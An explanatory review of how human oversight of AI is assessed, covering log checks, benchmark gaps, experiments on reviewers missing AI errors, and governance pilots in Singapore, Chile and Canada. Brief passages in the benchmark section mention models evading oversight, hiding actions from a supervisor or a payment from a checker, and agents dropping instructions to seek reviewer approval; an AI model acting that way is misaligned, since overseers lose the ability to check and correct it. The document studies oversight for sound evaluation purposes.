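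Software is well suited to checking logs. *ComplianceAtlas* looks for missing fields, such as the time, the output and the operator's identity, and checks whether the storage period is at least the six months the Act requires. It also looks for entries that the company can't trace to a version of the system.

A log can pass these checks and still be of little help to an investigator. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log may satisfy part of the duty to keep records but fail to support oversight if it doesn't show what its entries mean and how they relate. For example, an entry might read "14:02, officer 17, application 388, approve". If the log doesn't show whether "approve" was the model's recommendation or the officer's decision, nobody can tell whether the officer disagreed with the model.

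### Whether benchmarks cover oversight

Researchers have also tried to match existing benchmarks to legal requirements, and have found very little on human oversight. Guldimann and colleagues evaluated 12 language models against the principles behind the AI Act. They ran no tests for human agency and oversight because they concluded that the principle imposes no technical requirements on the underlying model. They also couldn't test how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results, because this has no clear technical definition and depends heavily on parts of the system other than the model.

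Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. They used a language model to label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests, taken from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The model's labels agreed substantially with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. None of the 194,955 questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, and only five tested autonomy.

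Of the 844 questions assigned to the risk of losing control of AI, 813 concerned misalignment with human intent, and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still hide its actions from a supervisor.

The zero for evading oversight is less surprising given the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues mostly chose tests that large AI developers commonly reported, such as exams in general knowledge and reasoning. They found that these tests left out evasion, but specialised tests might have covered it.

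Evading oversight is also a model capability. A benchmark could perfectly measure whether an agent tries to hide a payment without measuring whether the person checking payments would notice.

The gap has since narrowed for models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) collects 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorts them by the EU code's four main risks, including loss of control. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and finds that most risk categories now have at least one benchmark designed mainly to test them. But these benchmarks score the behaviour of AI systems, so they don't narrow the gap for human overseers.

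According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, no benchmark tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises earlier work to save space. For example, the summary could omit an instruction to ask a reviewer before making any payment over $1,000, and the reviewer would never receive the request.

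## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

In experiments, people who check AI outputs often miss errors, even when they are professionals working in their own field. Some do better with more experience, clearer warnings or a second opinion.

### Planted errors, hits and false alarms

To measure how well people catch errors, researchers usually take outputs with known answers, plant errors in some of them and have people check them all. Overriding a wrong output counts as a hit, accepting a wrong output as a miss, and overriding a right output as a false alarm. Researchers have to count false alarms as well as hits, because a reviewer who overrode everything would catch every error.

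Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. The theory separates people's sensitivity, or how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their response bias, or how readily they override. The formula for sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(40%) is −0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28.

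The subtraction makes sense if outputs vary in how suspicious they look to the reviewer, who overrides every output above some cutoff. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. If 10% of right outputs are above the cutoff, it is 1.28 standard deviations above the average right output. If 40% of wrong outputs are above the cutoff, it is 0.25 standard deviations above the average wrong output. The two averages are therefore 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 standard deviations apart, and this distance is d′. At a d′ of 0, a reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones. At a d′ of 3, a reviewer could catch 93% of errors while overriding 7% of right outputs.

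In small tests, a rate can easily be 0% or 100%, and the formula then fails because z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. A reviewer who catches all five errors then has a hit rate of 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 92%.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

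In the following example, a system produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Overriding an output reverses it, so each false alarm creates a new error.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 50) | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Right outputs overridden (of 950) | 95 | 109 | 0 |
| Override rate | 11.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Hit rate | 40% | 12% | n/a |
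| False-alarm rate | 10% | 11.5% | n/a |
| d′ | 1.03 | 0.03 | n/a |
| Errors at the end | 30 + 95 = 125 | 44 + 109 = 153 | 50 |

Reviewer A has some ability to spot errors and reviewer B has almost none, but both leave more errors than the system would have made alone. There are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even A's false-alarm rate of 10% creates 95 new errors. The EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". If all errors are equally bad, neither reviewer meets that standard.

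If a framework requires only a record of overrides, an assessor can't use that record to distinguish between the two reviewers. For AI Verify's check on overrides, each reviewer would produce a list of 115 overrides. The ICO expects organisations to log the reasons for overrides, which might help an assessor, but reviewer B could write a plausible reason for each override.

A cheap improvement would be to have an expert recheck each reviewer's 115 overrides. The expert would find that A was right in 20 cases (17%) and B in six (5%). Since 5% of all outputs are wrong, B could have done as well by picking files at random. This recheck wouldn't reveal the errors that the reviewers accepted, 30 for A and 44 for B. To estimate those, the organisation would also have to recheck a sample of accepted outputs or plant errors of its own.

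Telling a reviewer to be more vigilant may not help either. If A became more willing to override but no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, A might catch 35 of the 50 errors but also overturn 285 right outputs, leaving 300 errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends signal detection partly because it separates a change in skill from a change in the threshold for overriding, a distinction that overall results can hide.

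### When a missed error costs more

Review can still be worthwhile if missing an error does much more harm than a false alarm. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are scans that the system has marked "no tumour". The 50 wrong ones are missed cancers, and overriding a right one sends a healthy person for an unnecessary second scan. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the total harm is:

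- with no reviewer, 50 × 10 = 500
- with A, 30 × 10 + 95 = 395
- with B, 44 × 10 + 109 = 549

A's reviews are now worth having, but B's still aren't. A's reviews do more good than harm if a missed cancer is more than 4.75 times as bad as an unnecessary scan (95 ÷ 20). For B's reviews, the threshold is about 18 times (109 ÷ 6).

The costs also affect how readily a reviewer should override. Ignoring any separate benefits of correct decisions, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* for the best threshold, β, becomes:

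β = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

A reviewer should override an output only when the signs they see are at least β times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. If missing a wrong output and overriding a right one are equally bad, β is 19, and someone with A's skill should override only about one output in 1,000. If missing a wrong output is ten times as bad, β falls to 1.9. A's actual threshold is about 2.2, so in that case A already overrides at close to the best rate for that level of skill.

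An organisation therefore can't judge whether its overseers override too much or too little until it decides how bad each kind of error is.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A mammogram experiment published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 found one of the largest effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

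| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of these cases right. The researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as coming from a new AI product, so the study measured how people respond to advice they believe is from an AI. Because no real AI was involved, the study's age matters less than usual.

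Newer systems could make the problem worse by giving wrong advice in fluent, confident prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether doctors with AI training are vulnerable to a chatbot's errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious planted errors. Those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

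This result raises doubts about frameworks that accept training records as evidence of oversight, since all 44 physicians could have produced a certificate. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so they can't establish whether the doctors would have done better alone. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals also measured their accuracy without AI. According to a 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, right advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline. How much such a system helps a hospital therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

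### Professionals who receive discriminatory advice

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on professionals, with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

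The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan and decided how much to pay back. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or loan, and earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers split the professionals into three groups. One decided alone, another got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Those who got advice knew which type of AI it came from, and the researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

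The warning didn't make people trust the generic AI any less than the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women slightly, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and against Italians. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the bias over nationality.

However, the professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more money by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals' overrides partly reflected their own preferences, but an assessor who saw only the high override rate might have mistaken it for effective oversight.

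The AI systems were simple models trained on the 528 applicants, much weaker than those of 2026. The study is therefore limited evidence about trust in current systems, but the overseers' failure to correct for a disclosed bias doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength.

### Officials who agree with the machine

Research on public-sector decisions has found a similar pattern. Gaudeul and colleagues build on experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published in 2023. In those experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the experiments showed no sign of automation bias. But they were more likely to follow it when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which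 Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence".

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

An officer with good judgement would correct many of a faulty system's mistakes, but one with poor judgement would reject good advice. If every error planted in a test of oversight contradicts what officers already believe, they will catch most of them, and the test won't show whether they catch errors they are inclined to agree with.

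### Noticing an error without correcting it

Some overseers recognise errors and then do nothing about them. *EduPanel* (2026), which describes an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors in the system's outputs and had experts state how far they agreed with each output. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. By the formula above, these rates give a d′ of about 1.13, slightly better than reviewer A's.

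The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They changed 17% of their ratings where the AI was right and only 21% where it was wrong. A test that only has people mark suspicious outputs can therefore overstate how many errors they correct in practice. The forced-error test that Spain's AI supervisor recommends avoids this by also requiring the doctor to enter the right dose.

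Checking AI agents is harder still, because the mistake may be in any of many steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies and found that people reading a detailed record of an agent's actions missed small errors with large consequences. The researchers then designed a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that surveyed its reviewers about the display would probably overestimate how much it had improved oversight.

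### What has helped overseers

#### Warnings about particular cases

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent success, a trial of warnings on each case. The researchers gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green traffic light.

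The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the improvement is probably real but could be quite small. The physicians got both warnings together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families, so the doctors were using AI to check AI. This works as long as the models make different mistakes. If all three share ChatGPT's error, the doctor sees a reassuring light next to a wrong diagnosis and may be less likely to question it than with no light.

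#### Explanations

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations of AI advice don't consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They had 48 people with no relevant expertise decide whether to grant parole alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias, in varying order. To isolate the participants' own bias, they gave the same criminal histories to fictional candidates of different races and sexes.

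People were less biased by sex and ethnicity with the charts than when they decided alone, but only marginally fairer than with recommendations that had no charts. The recommendations were balanced by design, and the researchers generated the bias figures in the charts at random. The experiment is therefore evidence that bias warnings can influence people, but not that people can use them to correct a biased system. People did not correct the real bias in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

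#### Time and effort

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels that they believed came from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

This creates a problem for the override logs that some governments recommend. If a credit officer has to write a paragraph to reject a recommendation but can accept one with a click, the log may reduce the number of rejections. A bank could avoid this by requiring a short reason for either decision, although its officers would then need more time for each file.

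Human review can work very well when reviewers have time and something reliable to check against. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation with AI-drafted notes, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

One likely reason for the success is that a clinician can compare a note with what the patient said, whereas a credit officer can't check a recommendation against repayments that haven't happened yet. This fits the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Even in clinical notes, omissions are harder to catch than mistakes in the text, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

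#### Training and experience

Trained people are often better at catching AI errors, but it is hard to separate the effect of the training from the effect of who receives it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public on an identification task with an AI adviser. On easy cases where the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates are adjusted for differences in age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. But West Point selects its cadets as well as training them, so an employer couldn't expect to halve its staff's errors by giving them the same training.

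The evidence for practice with feedback is stronger. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. The task was to spot blasts, a type of cancerous white blood cell, which made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in practice images that gave people feedback on their answers. When they raised the share of blasts among the practice images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer blasts in the images that needed labels. Asking people for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

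A bank could use this idea by giving its credit officers practice files with many more errors than their real work contains. It would have to watch for extra false alarms, because such practice may mainly make people more willing to object.

#### A second opinion

If three people with reviewer A's skill vote independently on each output and the majority decides, they catch about 35% of the errors, compared with A's 40%, because each of them misses most errors. But the vote cuts the false alarm rate from 10% to 2.8%. The final number of errors falls from 125 with A alone to about 59, which is still more than the 50 with no reviewer.

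Epping and colleagues found the same effect in data from an earlier laboratory experiment with students. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more.

Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer and then combine the two judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that this gives more accurate results than using the AI as an adviser. This approach prevents the AI from influencing the person, but the person no longer makes the final decision, so it may not satisfy a rule such as Canada's that requires a human to do so.

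#### Authority

The evidence on how overseers' authority matters is weaker, because none of these experiments varied it. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 13 of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and didn't express willingness to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well.

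An override button is therefore unlikely to be enough if people believe their employer wants them to agree with the system. To test this, a manager could send half of a bank's officers a message saying that the bank expects them to reject bad recommendations.

### Why a test score may not predict everyday performance

Errors are usually much more common in experiments than in real work. They made up 30% of the later suggestions in the mammogram study and half of the cases in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial. Researchers raise the error rate because a test with 5% errors would need 1,000 files to include 50 of them.

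People miss rare targets more often than common ones. In the student experiment, the miss rate rose as blasts became rarer, even though the researchers told participants how common the blasts were. The same happens in radiology and airport baggage screening. A credit officer who catches 80% of errors in a test where half the files are wrong will therefore probably catch a smaller share at work, where one file in 20 is wrong. An organisation could get a more realistic figure by planting a few errors among hundreds of ordinary files over several weeks, if it can do so without harming anyone.

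As with Spain's forced-error tests, participants may also be more careful because they know someone is watching. However, some volunteers may care less about a fictional case than about a real patient.

Who takes part also matters. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it among such experts found much weaker evidence. The reviewers suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the AI properly. This is a fair criticism of the experiments with online workers, but the radiologists in the mammogram study were also experts doing familiar work, and wrong advice misled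 them badly.

Most controlled studies also use fairly artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of oversight, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). At a 2024 workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan prioritized how closely an evaluation matches the real-world conditions it is meant to represent. A bank would learn more about whether its officers catch errors from testing them on its own loan files, at their normal pace and with their usual screens, than from any published catch rate.

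## Pilots and case studies of frameworks in use

Testers and officials who have tried governance tools on real AI systems have found faults in both the systems and the tools, but have learned much less about human oversight. Singapore's 2025 pilot counted how many applications had a human in the loop, but its rules directed testers to focus on the software, and its published summary has no figures on how well those humans did their job.

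### Singapore's pilot with outside testers

The IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport's virtual concierge, a tool for screening job candidates and an assistant for investigating money laundering.

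The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model, or a similar model that also handles material such as images.
- It had to be live or intended to go live, which ruled out proofs of concept.
- The exercise had to focus on technical testing, not process compliance.
- Testers had to examine the application, not just the model inside it.
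- The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, although seven were in beta or available only to a limited group. One strength of the pilot is therefore that it mostly tested systems people were using.

The exclusion of process compliance matters more for oversight because all nine of AI Verify's oversight checks are process checks. A company could take part without completing any of them, so the pilot can't show whether they are useful or whether companies find them easy to complete.

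Twelve of the 17 applications had a human in the loop. The AI Verify Foundation says people were still significantly involved in the other five, but outside the application's immediate workflow. Its brochure lists the five risks that testers examined most as accuracy, content safety, unfair bias, reputation and compliance with regulations. Human oversight isn't among them, so the figure of 12 reflects only how companies designed their applications.

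### A hospital that wanted fewer manual checks

One pilot tested an application thoroughly but did not test the people who rely on it. Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built the application to read colonoscopy reports and laboratory reports on tissue samples. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of a patient's polyps, and recommends follow-up based on American guidelines.

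According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital wanted to use the application widely "without relying on manual human verification". It already scored the summaries with an off-the-shelf measure, but wasn't sure that the scores matched expert judgement. SoftServe, a consulting company, designed a more detailed test using about 100 anonymised past reports, for which the hospital's experts had supplied the correct answers. The test had three parts:

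1. SoftServe compared the facts that the application extracted with the experts' facts.
2. It compared the application's recommendation with the experts' recommendation.
3. It checked the output for contradictions. For example, if a report had no adenomas, a type of polyp, the output shouldn't give a size for the largest one. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into code to check whether each recommendation followed from them.

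The accuracy results are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe published some of what they learned. Sometimes the application got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation. For example, a simplified guideline might call for early follow-up if a patient has either a large polyp or many polyps. If the application records a large polyp as small in a patient who has many, its recommendation will still be right, and a test of recommendations alone would miss the mistake. The same mistake would delay follow-up for a patient with a single large polyp.

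The team also concluded that 100 documents were too few to capture how much medical reports vary, and mentioned 1,000 as a possible number for estimating real-world accuracy. If an application gets 95 of 100 recommendations right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 right out of 1,000, it runs from about 93.5% to 96%. With the smaller sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about one in nine to one in 50, which is too wide a range for the hospital to decide whether to stop checking by hand.

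SoftServe planned to check the experts' answers for contradictions too, but didn't do so during the pilot. An expert's mistake could therefore have been counted as the application's.

The test didn't have clinicians check the application's summaries, so it can't show whether they would notice a wrong polyp size. The hospital had most of the material needed to test this. It could have given clinicians some of the 100 reports, along with summaries containing a few planted errors, and counted how many of the errors they corrected. The pilot test took the two teams about 30 hours, so adding a small check like this would probably have been feasible.

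Two of the team's suggestions could help a reviewer. The application could show the passage each fact came from, and it could send cases to a person when its confidence is low. The hospital would need to test both with clinicians to know whether they help catch more errors.

### A chatbot that needed local rules

The AI Verify Foundation presented a customer-service chatbot at an industry event. The chatbot's testers covered common risks, such as made-up answers and leaked data, as well as sensitivities about religion, race, politics and royalty. They concluded that a company can't simply copy guardrails, the filters on a chatbot's inputs and outputs, from one setting to another.

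A joke about a king may be harmless in one country and a crime in another, and a filter strict enough for the second country would block ordinary questions in the first. So the company needs someone with local knowledge to decide what the filter should block before a tester can measure whether it works.

### Experts who test and people who oversee

The AI Verify Foundation reports that participants overwhelmingly supported the view that human experts are critical at every stage of testing. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* describes these stages as running from designing the right tests to interpreting the results.

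In the hospital case, only medical experts could supply the correct answers and decide what a good summary looks like. They also had to deal with unusual cases that the coded guidelines didn't cover. Participants often used language models as judges because people can't score everything, but humans had to design and calibrate those judges carefully.

This is not evidence that human oversight of live systems works. Suppose a specialist spends an afternoon writing correct answers for 100 old reports, working from the originals without seeing the application's answers. The following week, she reviews the application's summaries between appointments, with less time and the application's answer already on her screen. The experiments with radiologists suggest that she could be excellent at the first job and poor at the second.

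Her mistakes also matter more at work than in the test. A wrong answer she writes down for the test will make the measured accuracy slightly off, but if she approves a wrong summary at work, a patient may come back for a check-up years too late.

Labelling test cases can compete with reviewing live ones for specialists' time. The hospital's testers found it hard to get continuing help from busy experts.

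### The sandbox and AI agents

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each round of testing lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report. Participants don't receive regulatory approval. The risks that testers consider now include "lack of human oversight", an improvement on the pilot's list of most-tested risks. However, the OECD traces the risks to the IMDA's starter kit, which doesn't test how well a reviewer performs.

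By May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). This total appears to include the pilot, because the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 cases from 2025 and 13 from 2026. Changi General Hospital and two technology companies, Fourtitude and NCS, appear in both years, which is modest evidence that participants find the exercise worthwhile.

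Few of the pilot's applications used AI agents. The 2026 cases include a hiring agent and an accounting application that uses autonomous agents for part of its work. The AI Verify Foundation considers it necessary to test an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final output. If an accounting agent recorded one supplier's invoice as $500 too high and another's as $500 too low, the monthly total would still be correct. A test of the total would pass, but the company would pay both suppliers the wrong amount. A human reviewer who saw only the total would also miss the errors.

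Companies seem to be cautious about how much they let agents do. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI Systems in the Real World* describes an event where Anup Kumar of IBM said that most of IBM's clients in the region were enthusiastic about agents that use tools and carry out several steps, but were limiting the agents' autonomy for now. This is one supplier's impression of its customers, so it is weak evidence about companies in general.

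Singapore ran a separate AI Agents Sandbox with Google. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*, the sandbox began in August 2025, lasted about four months and covered three uses of agents that operate a computer. The results were published on 20 May 2026. *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, reports strong potential for automation and public services, along with risks in oversight, cybersecurity and privacy.

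### Faults that appear only in use

While Singapore's pilot tested applications, Kate Kaye of the World Privacy Forum studied the governance tools themselves. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compares the use of government tools in Canada, Chile and Singapore. Kaye concludes that tools need adequate assessment before release, but that certain shortcomings in some tools may become visible only once governments use them. The areas for refinement include how people apply and interpret a tool's measurements, how agencies implement the tool, and what its users want from it.

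#### Chile: a fairness score as an argument against human review

Kaye's earlier interviews in Chile include an example of all three. SUSESO, a social security agency, has about 80 people who decide medical claims, including appeals over pay during sick leave. They received around 200,000 claims in a year, or roughly ten per person per working day. The agency bought a machine learning model to speed up these decisions and commissioned an audit of another model, which it already used for claims about work-related mental illness.

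For both purchases, it had to use a government bidding template that included criteria on bias, transparency and data protection. In *When Purchasing AI* (Kaye, 2024), the project manager, Rodrigo Moya, complains that the template gave more weight to price and competition than to those criteria. A low bid could therefore make up for a supplier's lack of experience in reducing bias.

The template also gave no guidance on how officials should work with a model. Moya worried that a good result on a fairness assessment could strengthen the case for removing officials from the decision. Suppose a model decides all 200,000 claims and gets 3% of them wrong, with the same error rate for men and women. It could do well on an accurate test of fairness between the sexes and still make 6,000 wrong decisions a year.

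Moya still thought the template had done some good. It forced suppliers to analyse the effects of their systems, and it gave him a reason to spend time on ethical questions despite deadlines and a tight budget. But the template was compulsory for only about a year. Chile's procurement agency revoked it in December 2023 to adapt it to a new law, and the guidance that followed was voluntary.

#### Canada: uneven answers and unexpected readers

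Canada's scored questionnaire for automated decision systems has had a longer trial. In *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the questionnaire, acknowledges that the quality of completed assessments varies, although it has improved since 2019. IT departments often completed the early ones without enough knowledge of law or social effects. Deshaies and a colleague, Dawn Hall, recommend teams that also include lawyers and specialists in the subject. The wording of a questionnaire can't guarantee that the people answering it have this knowledge.

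The assessments were also useful to people outside government. Nearly half of the 22 published by August 2024 covered systems at the immigration department, and William Tao, an immigration lawyer, used them as his main public source of information about those systems. One included an analysis of effects by sex and age, which Tao had not expected the department to publish. It helped lawyers discover that travel history and country of origin affected how a system sorted applicants, which an impact score alone would not have shown.

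Australia looked for such problems before finalising its own tool. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tried a draft impact assessment in 21 agencies in late 2024 and used the findings to inform the next version. Kaye's conclusion supports testing a tool before requiring it, because a draft is easier to correct than a form that departments already have to use.

### An outside assessor in two organisations

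In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier review that found no evidence of usability or effectiveness for about two-thirds of responsible AI tools. They designed a framework for outside assessors and tried it on two systems.

The assessor first interviews people connected with the system, from senior managers to end users and, ideally, the people it affects. The assessor also collects material such as data, code and test results. The assessor then uses a table of criteria to grade the process and the outcome separately, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", at each stage of the system's life. The final report gives an overall grade and recommends improvements.

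The first system tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The researchers interviewed four employees. One said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for" because it hadn't adequately consulted the intended users. Another said managers had wanted to show that they were doing something with AI.

The second system, which was still being tested, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three end users. One user wanted to know what effect the model would have later on but had no way to get concrete information. This is a serious gap for oversight, since an official who never learns what happened to a family can't tell which recommendations were wrong.

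No software test would have produced these useful findings, but it is less clear how much the framework contributed. Employees who know that nobody wanted their product may well say so in any long interview with an outsider. Kim and colleagues accept that one-off audits might find similar problems, but argue that a standard framework also lets people compare systems. Comparison requires different assessors to give the same system similar grades, and some of the six experts Kim and colleagues interviewed warned that assessors' judgements could be inconsistent.

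The six experts mostly thought the framework was sound and usable, but they judged it after a ten-minute presentation. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment.

The framework grades both process and outcomes, but the researchers collected no data on the systems' performance or other outcomes. They also applied the criteria to the same first case they had used to develop them, which is normal in design work but makes that case a weak test. Part of the funding came from the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services and was one of the testers in Singapore's pilot. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their evidence exploratory.

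### Volunteers, promoters and missing comparisons

Singapore's participants volunteered, and a company that knows its chatbot is unreliable has little reason to invite a tester and then publish a case study. Good results from volunteers may therefore not apply to other companies. Faults are more informative, because if companies confident enough to volunteer still have serious problems, others probably have them too. Chile and Canada avoid some of this selection bias because their agencies had to use the tools.

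The organisers also benefit if the pilots succeed. The IMDA wants companies to adopt AI and the market for testing to grow, and the testing firms want customers. Their findings may still be accurate, but the problems they admit deserve more weight than their praise. The hospital team had nothing obvious to gain by reporting that its sample was too small, and neither did Deshaies by acknowledging weak assessments.

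None of these projects compared similar organisations with and without the framework, so it's unclear how much of any improvement the framework caused. Suppose ten clinics adopt a framework, and the number of wrong summaries that reach patients falls from 50 a month to 30. If the supplier also updated the model for everyone, and the number fell from 50 to 32 at ten similar clinics without the framework, the framework can account for only about two of the 20 errors avoided each month.

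Kim and colleagues say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years. According to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also found little evidence about whether AI governance measures achieve their aims, partly because organisations tend to count published principles and completed risk assessments instead.

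A government can rarely train every agency to use a framework at once, so some have to wait. It could get better evidence of the framework's effect by choosing the first agencies by lottery, recording errors at all agencies from the start, and comparing the trained agencies with those still waiting.

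## Records of whether frameworks are used and oversight works

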